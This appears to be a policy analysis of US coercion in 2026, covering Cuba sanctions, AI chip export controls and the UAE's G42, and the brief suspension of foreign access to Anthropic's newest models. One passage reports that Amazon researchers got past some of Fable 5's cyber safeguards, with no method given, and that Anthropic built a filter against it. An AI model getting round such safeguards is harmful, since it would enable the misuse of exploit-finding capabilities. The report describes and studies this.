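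The word "blockade" matters because, in international law, a blockade is an act of war in which armed forces stop ships of every country from reaching an enemy's ports. Partly for this reason, President Kennedy called his 1962 naval cordon around Cuba a "quarantine". A 1974 UN General Assembly resolution lists blockade as an example of aggression. An embargo is only a refusal to trade, and states have wide freedom to refuse. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over its attacks on Nicaragua, but did not accept that the US trade embargo broke the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

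Most of the 2026 measures work by threatening companies and governments, so they fall far short of a naval blockade. They also go well beyond an embargo, because they punish foreigners for trade that doesn't involve the United States. PBS's *What's happening between U.S. and Cuba* linked to a report that the Russian tanker docked "after U.S. allows passage". Allowing passage implies that the United States could have stopped the ship, which is awkward for the American position. Interceptions at sea are harder to defend than sanctions, because stopping a foreign ship on the high seas usually requires the consent of its flag state.

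Cuba also accuses the United States of genocide and collective punishment, and puts the damage from all American sanctions at $8.08 billion in the year to February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Cuba denounces U.S. fuel blockade on power generation* (2026). The genocide charge is weak because genocide requires an intent to destroy a people, and Washington wants to change Cuba's government. UN experts have also warned of collective punishment, but the ban on it comes from the law of armed conflict, and the two countries are not at war.

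The human rights objection is more serious. In June the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, demanded an immediate end to the measures because of the "widespread harm" they were causing. The White House replied that they targeted leaders and organisations that threatened American security (Alvarez, 2026, *US Warns Cuban Regime*). That may be true of the sanctions lists, but cutting a country's fuel supply by half inevitably affects people other than its leaders, and UN agencies had been reporting those effects since March. No court is likely to settle the matter, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

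### The talks

In February Rubio secretly met Raúl Guillermo Rodríguez Castro, a grandson of the former president Raúl Castro, on the sidelines of a Caribbean summit. Díaz-Canel confirmed on March 13 that the two governments were talking, and American officials visited Havana in April. According to AP (2026), Washington wanted Cuba to end political repression, free political prisoners and liberalise its economy. Washington has also told Cuba to stop cooperating with American adversaries.

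Cuba met some of these demands. It announced the release of 51 prisoners, though the human rights group Cubalex could confirm only 24 political prisoners among them (IntelliNews, *US and Cuba talk in Havana but cannot agree*). By the end of June it had approved a series of free-market reforms. But its foreign minister said on June 30 that the talks were at a standstill (ABC News, *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*, 2026). In August its UN ambassador asked why Washington kept adding sanctions that blocked the economic opening it had demanded (AP, *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy*, 2026).

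Washington may have wanted Cuba's leaders gone. In May American prosecutors indicted Raúl Castro, and Rubio said that Cuba's economic course could not change while its current leaders remained. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Díaz-Canel Emphasizes Open Communication Channels with the U.S., but Stresses Equal Terms* that Díaz-Canel ruled out talks that depended on changing the political system. In October Cuba's top diplomat in Washington said that contacts continued but formal negotiations had not begun, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cuba denies formal US negotiations as Donald Trump tightens pressure on Havana*.

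American law also limits what a president can offer. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 allows the embargo to end only after a transitional or democratically elected government takes over, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained* (2026) points out. Trump could still withdraw his own orders of January and May, so a smaller bargain, such as fuel in exchange for the release of prisoners, is legally possible. Ricardo Herrero of the Cuba Study Group told CNN that a deal with this administration might outlast one with the Democrats, much as Richard Nixon, a firm anti-communist, could open relations with China. He has a point, since Rubio would be the person most likely to attack a deal made by anyone else. But Cuba's leaders have also watched prosecutors indict Maduro and soldiers come to seize him, and their own former president is now under indictment.

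### Harm without compliance

The leaders in the earlier example valued their position at 100 and expected to end up at −25 if punished. A fuel shortage may hurt a ruling party much less, because its members presumably have petrol and generators. Suppose it leaves them at 40. They will then refuse any demand that would lose them more than 60, even if punishment is certain and they are sure no second demand will follow. If they see a one-in-four chance of a second demand, the limit falls to 35. Cuba's leaders might lose less than that from economic reform, especially as they need investment anyway, but they would lose far more by giving up power.

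Washington presumably hopes that misery will make the leaders' position unsafe, through protests or a split at the top. This had not happened by early December. *U.S. Official Issues Stern Warning to Cuban Regime* (Soto, 2026) cites Patrick Oppmann, CNN's correspondent in Cuba, who found in late November that the government kept tight internal control and that Washington had identified nobody to play Delcy Rodríguez's part. *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo* (Garbey, 2026) described a population surviving the power cuts with resignation and fear. People who spend the day looking for water have little time to organise, and many of the likeliest protesters have already emigrated. Discontent can stay hidden until it erupts, so the calm in November is weak evidence that 2027 will be calm too.

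Washington has meanwhile begun to look for help inside Cuba. Euronews' *Rubio calls on Cubans seeking change to partner with CIA* (2026) reported that in October Rubio urged Cubans who wanted change to partner discreetly with the CIA. As in Venezuela, it was the stronger state that turned to covert methods. His appeal may have made life harder for dissidents, whom the Cuban government has long accused of working for the CIA.

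Cuban officials had privately hoped that the Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections would bring some relief, but an American official told CNN that it would not. On December 4 Trump said that Cuba would "soon" be free and that its leaders wanted a deal. The same day, a Canadian pilot dropped leaflets over Havana calling for free elections. Díaz-Canel called the leaflet drop an aggressive escalation, and the State Department denied any American involvement.

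In May, Responsible Statecraft described the policy as an attempt to change the regime by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, the policy was heading for failure by that standard. Rubio set a later deadline in August, when he said that Havana could not wait out the next two and a half years (Delgado, 2026, *Marco Rubio Warns Cuban Regime*), which run to the end of Trump's term in January 2029. The policy will have succeeded if by then Cuba has freed its political prisoners, independent groups can confirm their release, and the government has legalised opposition parties and set an election date. If the Communist Party still rules alone, the policy will have failed, however poor the island has become. An American invasion would be brute force and would suggest that coercion had failed. If the aim was only to open Cuba's economy, the policy could already be called a partial success,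 but the administration has not claimed one and responded to the reforms with more sanctions.

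## AI chip licences and the United Arab Emirates' break with Huawei

Unlike Cuba, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a small, rich American partner in the Gulf, gave way quickly when the United States controlled an import it wanted. G42, the country's leading artificial intelligence (AI) company, wanted the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and it needed American permission to buy them. In 2023 American officials began pressing G42 over its ties to China. By the following spring the company had promised to stop buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and said it had sold its Chinese investments.

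### How a chip reaches a data centre

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone.

| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and AMD (United States), using mostly American software |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced kind |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), for nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
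| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle (United States), among others |

China has companies at every step, but it cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and without them its factories struggle to make good chips in large numbers.

Most chip manufacturing happens outside the United States, so Washington relies on both its partners' cooperation and the application of its own law abroad. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, though not as tightly as some in Congress would like. American law also covers many foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rules. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, explains that these rules combine a test of the product with a test of its destination, use or buyer. If a Taiwanese factory uses American technology to make a chip for a customer in Abu Dhabi, the sale can need an American licence even though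 the chip never enters the United States. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so few AI chips fall outside the rules.

The United States had already applied such a rule to Huawei in 2020, so TSMC stopped supplying the company that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 percent the next year. But Huawei survived, and in August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

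The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks of money, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what others do there (the "panopticon effect") and cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). The New York banks gave the United States both powers over Iran. Chip licences also give it both, because exporters must name the recipient and officials can refuse the licence.

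But cutting off chips is a weaker threat than cutting off payments in that the harm takes longer to arrive. A bank that loses its dollar account is in trouble the same day, while a country that loses its chip supplier can keep using the chips it already has for years, so the cutoff mostly hurts its future plans. Chips in a warehouse in Malaysia are also harder to monitor than payments that have to pass through New York.

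### The American rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences, and it has changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs licences for the best AI chips and for chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, and licences for more than 40 other countries, including the UAE |
| December 2024 | New controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, and 140 more companies on a restricted list |
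| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule caps sales to most countries |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case |
| July 2026 | The UAE's government and approved companies no longer need licences |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies, and for five more countries |

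BIS (2023) said the October 2023 changes were meant to restrict China's access to technology that could modernise its armed forces. The changes covered the UAE and its neighbours largely because chips might reach China through them. Washington's leverage over G42 was therefore partly a by-product of its policy towards China.

### The deal with G42

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. White House officials reportedly raised concerns about the company with him in June 2023, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, as Fortune (2023) reported. A House of Representatives committee asked for an investigation of G42 in January 2024. In February the company announced that its investment arm had sold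 all its Chinese holdings, including an estimated $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. L'Orient Today, citing a CSIS report, reported that G42 dismantled and threw away Huawei equipment in front of Microsoft officials. The Biden administration let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to the UAE on strict security conditions, which included cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to the think tank CEPA. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, called Microsoft's role as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development", Fortune (2024) reported.

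President Trump then offered the UAE much more. When he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a plan for a five-gigawatt campus of data centres, which would use about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not disclosed crucial terms and might not have settled them.

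The chips came more slowly than the announcement suggested. Microsoft received licences for its own Emirati data centres in September 2025. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute (2026) urged the government to publish these requirements. Unless they were published, outsiders could not tell what G42 had agreed to or check whether it complied.

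### Why the Emiratis agreed

Whether this was coercion is debatable and depends on the baseline. In early 2023 G42 could buy American chips like most other customers, so compared with that period, Washington took something away and offered to give it back. If the baseline is 2024, Washington offered access to a scarce product, along with Microsoft's money, in return for a change of supplier. Most successful pressure probably mixes threats and rewards, but the reward here was unusually large, so the case is weaker evidence of what a threat to withhold chips would achieve on its own.

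The demand was also small. G42 had to replace some servers and sell some shares, and nobody asked the ruling family to give up power, territory or weapons. Suppose that, on the scale of the earlier example, breaking with Huawei was a loss of 10 for the Emirati leaders and losing American chips would be a loss of 30. They would comply if they saw more than a one-in-three chance of losing the chips if they refused. If they were certain that complying would bring another demand of the same size, the threshold would rise only to two in three. The Emiratis could therefore comply without trusting Washington very much, since they could expect the next demand to be no more than an annoyance.

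A similar American request had failed two years earlier. The Trump administration had agreed in its last weeks in office to sell the UAE fifty F-35 fighters, and the Biden administration wanted Huawei kept out of the country's mobile networks before delivering them. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, complaining that the terms limited its sovereignty. The UAE had the same rulers and the same Chinese supplier on both occasions, and was equally friendly to the United States.

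The size of the demand may explain the difference, since replacing a national phone network is harder than replacing one company's servers. But the UAE also had another source of fighters, and had ordered eighty Rafales from France less than two weeks before it suspended the talks, whereas in 2023 nobody else could sell it chips as good as Nvidia's. Both explanations probably contribute, but one comparison is not enough to tell how much each one matters.

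### How far the break went

G42's promises covered only one group of companies. L'Orient Today still described Huawei as a major provider of mobile networks and cloud services in the Gulf, and doubted that Abu Dhabi had fully distanced itself from Chinese technology. A report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee cites press accounts that G42 had provided American technology that China used to improve its missiles, and that G42 had moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. The staff were attacking Trump's policy, and the underlying intelligence is secret. But moving shares between firms controlled by the same people would be an easy way to technically meet the demand.

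Anyone visiting the building could have verified parts of the break, such as the removal of servers. It is much harder to establish that no engineer passes on what he knows or that no Chinese customer uses a data centre under another name. The United States therefore got the most reliable compliance with the part of its demand that probably mattered least.

Washington gave up much of its leverage in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the Emirati government and two Emirati AI companies, which Freifeld identifies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42, to import advanced chips without a licence. The rule credits the UAE with "a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war against Iran. It also moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of that group outside the international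 export control regimes.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that the United States got little in return, with no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. They add that limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres disappeared because BIS had written them into licences that the UAE no longer needed.

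The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* reports that the Emiratis committed to match their AI investments at home with investments in American data centres, and that G42 plans to become a mainly American-owned company. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the criticism inaccurate and argued that the change in export status would strengthen AI security.

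Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump. The White House denies any conflict of interest. If private deals helped the UAE win its new status, as critics claim, it is a poor example of a state rewarded for complying.

Washington kept some control. The two companies have to become American by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. The July rule also kept the restrictions based on what chips are used for, and in November BIS extended them to remote use by Chinese companies. A large Emirati data centre that rents chips to Chinese customers therefore appears to need a licence again, which answers one of the objections Leber and colleagues raised in August.

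### From one company to the whole world

CEPA says the agreement with G42 inspired the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days in office. According to CFR, the rule left a few close allies free of restrictions and kept very strict ones on China, Russia, Iran and others. About 150 countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Switzerland and the UAE. Each country in this middle group could import roughly 50,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 by the end of 2027. Governments could raise their cap, and companies could get separate allowances, by accepting American security conditions.

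In principle this would have repeated the G42 bargain with many other countries. It would also have made smuggling harder, because smugglers could not simply have moved to another country that had no limit. But unlike G42, which had given Washington a specific reason for concern, most of these countries had done nothing to provoke a restriction. CFR reports that many governments were furious, especially in the Gulf.

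The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned the same day that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law. The two announcements complement each other, because a country is more likely to stay with an American supplier if it is allowed to buy American chips and has reason to fear buying Chinese ones. The caps were never enforced, so they don't show whether the bargain would have worked on 150 countries.

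Trump's State Department then invited governments to join Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 whose members promise to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first members, and the UAE joined in January 2026. The EU and several European governments signed in late June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, even though the administration was then restricting foreign access to some American AI models.

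Pax Silica gathers most of the states that control a step in making chips, so it could make joint refusals easier. But its declaration is not binding, and members still worry about Washington acting alone. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A. J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere expected governments to work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't". Leber and colleagues give the early example of MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that has expanded its stake in a data centre near Paris anchored by the French AI company Mistral.

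### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent. A company in Beijing could not legally import the best Nvidia chips, but it could use them over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. Since November 19, the rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other states under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule should stop Chinese companies from training such models in one foreign data centre or several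 linked ones.

BIS now also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than most countries to pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Singapore is included even though it was one of the first members of Pax Silica.

The rule also contains a threat against governments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or the blacklisting of their companies. The threat resembles the secondary sanctions the United States used against buyers of Iranian oil. The United States is asking Malaysia to police its own data centres to keep a product Malaysia wants, again a modest demand with a valuable reward.

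In early December it was too early to judge the results. Data centres already serving Chinese customers had until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS was taking comments until January 19. Stan reports that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual admission that suggests the administration was divided over it.

### Smuggling and Chinese alternatives

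Chips also reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little American authorities know about where chips go after they leave the factory.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. It reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Singapore has investigated the company over possible false declarations, but no court had found it guilty when the November rule came out.

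According to the official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the case in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that Commerce was responding to reports that it had knowingly ignored smuggling.

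Washington had reason to fear a serious clash with China, which controls a chokepoint of its own. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, and some foreign car factories ran short and stopped work. The United States blocked sales of chip design software to China in May and lifted the ban in July, after China agreed to release more rare earths.

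In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths, a claim that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rules. Three weeks later Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have restricted thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Farrell and Newman's argument applies to Beijing as well as to Washington, and when two states each control a hub the other needs, each has to be careful about using its own.

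China is also replacing American chips with its own, though slowly. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. But Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. They seem to have preferred some years of worse chips to lasting dependence on the United States. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened American controls by replacing a presumption against selling China the H200 with case-by-case review.

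Small states can't resist American pressure as China does, because they lack its factories and rare earths, but they could benefit from its success. If Huawei had enough good chips to export, the UAE would have something like the choice it had over fighter aircraft in 2021, and an American licence would be worth less to it. Huawei was too short of chips in 2025 to offer that choice, so American leverage over countries like the UAE depends on how long the shortage lasts.

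### States with no chips to lose

A threat to withhold chips works only on a government that has them or expects to get them. North Korea does neither, because American law already requires a licence for almost anything sold there except food and medicine, and UN sanctions ban much of the rest of its trade. Iran and Cuba face embargoes nearly as broad. The November rule on remote access also covers all three, but it takes away very little that they could legally have had.

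If another chip ban would do 1 unit of harm to Kim Jong Un's government and 30 units to the Emirati leaders, Kim would refuse to give up anything he valued at more than 1 unit, even if he were certain that the ban would follow. Better enforcement would increase the harm to his government somewhat by making smuggled and rented chips scarcer, but not to anything near the value he places on nuclear weapons.

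North Korea also has little need to train its own leading AI model, which a chip ban would prevent because training one takes tens of thousands of chips. Kim's hackers and false job applicants can use models that others have already trained, and a few dozen smuggled chips would be enough to run a good open-weight model for many of them.

The United States could instead reward a defiant state with chips it lacks, and the UAE's case shows that rewards can work. But the Emiratis had the money, electricity and companies to profit from hundreds of thousands of chips. North Korea has little of any of these, and its government might not want foreign inspectors in its data centres. In 2019 Kim Jong Un asked for relief from sanctions on coal and textiles, which suggests that ordinary trade would interest him more than chips.

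## Cutting foreign users off from AI models and cloud services

A government that can't train a leading AI model can still use an American one over the internet, so the United States can withhold models as well as chips. On June 12, 2026, it barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from Anthropic's two newest models. The order lasted eighteen days. It showed that the United States could cut off foreign access, but it wasn't coercion because the United States made no demands of any foreign government.

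### The order of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which blocks most requests to find or exploit flaws, went on general sale after weeks of testing in which the US government took part.

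Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, including foreign employees in its own offices. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

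Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in the letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that Amazon's method had found only minor flaws, and that recalling products over such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

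Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. If that is right, China could have gained very little from Amazon's method even without the order. But Anthropic also expected that somebody would eventually find a much broader way past the safeguards, so the government had some reason to worry.

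More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic on June 14. The company's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed off. On June 30 he withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

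Lutnick may have exceeded his authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, but Lutnick withdrew the order soon afterwards.

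### Who lost access, and who faced a demand

Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. NATO was among the foreign institutions that lost access to Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Canada lost access it had received only that month, according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*.

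Reports are less clear about what the European Union lost. The Next Web describes its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, both as negotiating for access and as having lost it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost it days later. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations testing an earlier preview of Mythos kept their access.

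Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance". Washington named nothing that Britain could offer in exchange.

The government directed its demands at Anthropic. Before the order, the company had refused to pause its release. Afterwards it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power, and staff to help with testing. If this was coercion of a company, it worked within three weeks. The demands were modest, and Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle.

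The order probably influenced other companies too. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order as an implicit threat behind every later request. In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for new models but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

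### The prosecutor's email and the refinery

Two smaller cases from 2025 involved Microsoft's office software. In February President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Trump accused the court of baseless actions against the United States and Israel. In May, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

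Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft later told a British parliamentary committee that it had been in contact with the court throughout, and it maintains that the court decided on user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Khan lost his account and the court kept its service, but the two sides differ on who disconnected him. Their versions would be compatible if Microsoft said it could not serve a man under sanctions and the court then removed him to protect everyone else's access.

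The sanctions on Khan, unlike the June order, were meant to change the court's behaviour. They also cut him off from his British bank accounts, so the loss of his email was a small part of the pressure. The United States later sanctioned four of the court's judges, JusticeInfo reported, which suggests that the court had not given way. In October 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package.

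The other case concerned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then cut off its email, Teams accounts and access to its own stored data. Reported dates for the cut-off range from about July 22 to July 28. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored everything on the morning of July 30, shortly before a hearing. The company later said the court had decided in its favour, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). But Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that Nayara withdrew its case once the service was back.

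Nayara also had to run its refinery at a lower rate that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of email. The Indian company Rediff supplied replacement email but could not recover the old messages and files, according to Outlook Business.

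Nobody asked India's government for a concession in return for restoring Nayara's email. But the case suggests that a large country has some protection against a foreign supplier. Microsoft has offices and customers in India, where it is subject to Indian courts. A small state whose market matters little to Microsoft might have waited longer for service to resume.

### Why nobody can stockpile a hosted model

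When an official in Ottawa asks a hosted model a question, the text goes to the provider's data centre, where the model runs on the provider's chips, and only the answer comes back. The provider can cut off access at any moment. The official would then have no copy to use, because the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, never leave the provider.

Foreign users can't stockpile access to a hosted AI model, so they lose it as soon as the provider cuts them off. Oil importers can prepare for an embargo by storing oil. After the 1973 oil crisis, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members now have to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Ukraine was relying on both kinds of supply when Trump froze aid in March 2025. Its army could keep firing the American shells it already had, but it immediately stopped receiving American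 coordinates for long-range strikes.

Supply is also more concentrated in AI than in commodities. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* notes that commodities have many sellers, while a handful of companies can extend or withdraw access to AI. It warns that these companies' home governments may force them to act as tools of foreign policy, which the June order came close to doing.

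Users who are cut off keep what a model has already produced, such as working software or a translated law. A cut-off therefore does the most harm where people constantly need new answers, for instance to monitor a network for intruders. It can also block customers from data they stored with the provider, as happened to Nayara.

A provider can restore access as quickly as it can withdraw it, which helps a coercer by letting it offer immediate relief. But a government that makes a concession to regain access is exposed to the same threat the next day. The relief is therefore worth less to the target than a delivery of fuel, which nobody can take back once a power station has burned it.

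### How much a cut-off would hurt

The harm depends on how much a government relies on hosted models and how good its substitute is. Suppose that, on the scale of the earlier example, these models are worth 30 a year to a country's leaders. If switching to a substitute takes a month and the substitute provides 80 percent of the value, then in a year-long cut-off the leaders lose 2.5 in the month without a model and 5.5 over the remaining eleven, or 8 in all. They would refuse to give up anything worth more than 8 to them, even if they were certain of losing access. A 5 percent chance of a ruinous second demand would lower that limit to 3.

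If switching took six months and the substitute did only half the job, the loss would rise to 22.5. That would be enough to obtain a concession like the Emirati break with Huawei, valued at 10 in the earlier example.

Real values for these numbers are hard to find. Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, argues that institutions in Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Gulf increasingly depend on American models, and Just Security describes AI as spreading through power grids, hospitals and banks. Neither measures how badly losing access would hurt any state. The June episode is a poor test because the two models were three days old, so few people could have come to rely on them. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, noted that customers lost only Anthropic's two best models and kept the rest of the service.

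Chinese open-weight models are the most obvious fallback. Once a ministry has downloaded such a model, neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, briefly led one ranking of open-weight models. Researchers in Montreal have trained a version of Qwen, another Chinese model, on 20 African languages.

The ministry still needs somewhere to run the model. A small cluster of chips might be enough to serve a few hundred officials, but serving a whole economy takes large data centres, and most of those use American chips, whose export Washington can license or refuse. The ministry also depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions.

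In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best American ones. That lag matters little for drafting letters or translating documents, but far more in cyber defence, where an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the defender's older one misses. Losing access to a model like Mythos is therefore more dangerous for an ally than losing access to an ordinary chatbot.

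A cut-off can also harm the country that imposes it. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*. Stratfor wrote in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

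Sales figures don't show much damage so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion in July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the order barely changed its central estimate. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. But worldwide revenue could hide losses abroad, and customers may react differently to a cut-off that lasts a year.

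### How governments reacted

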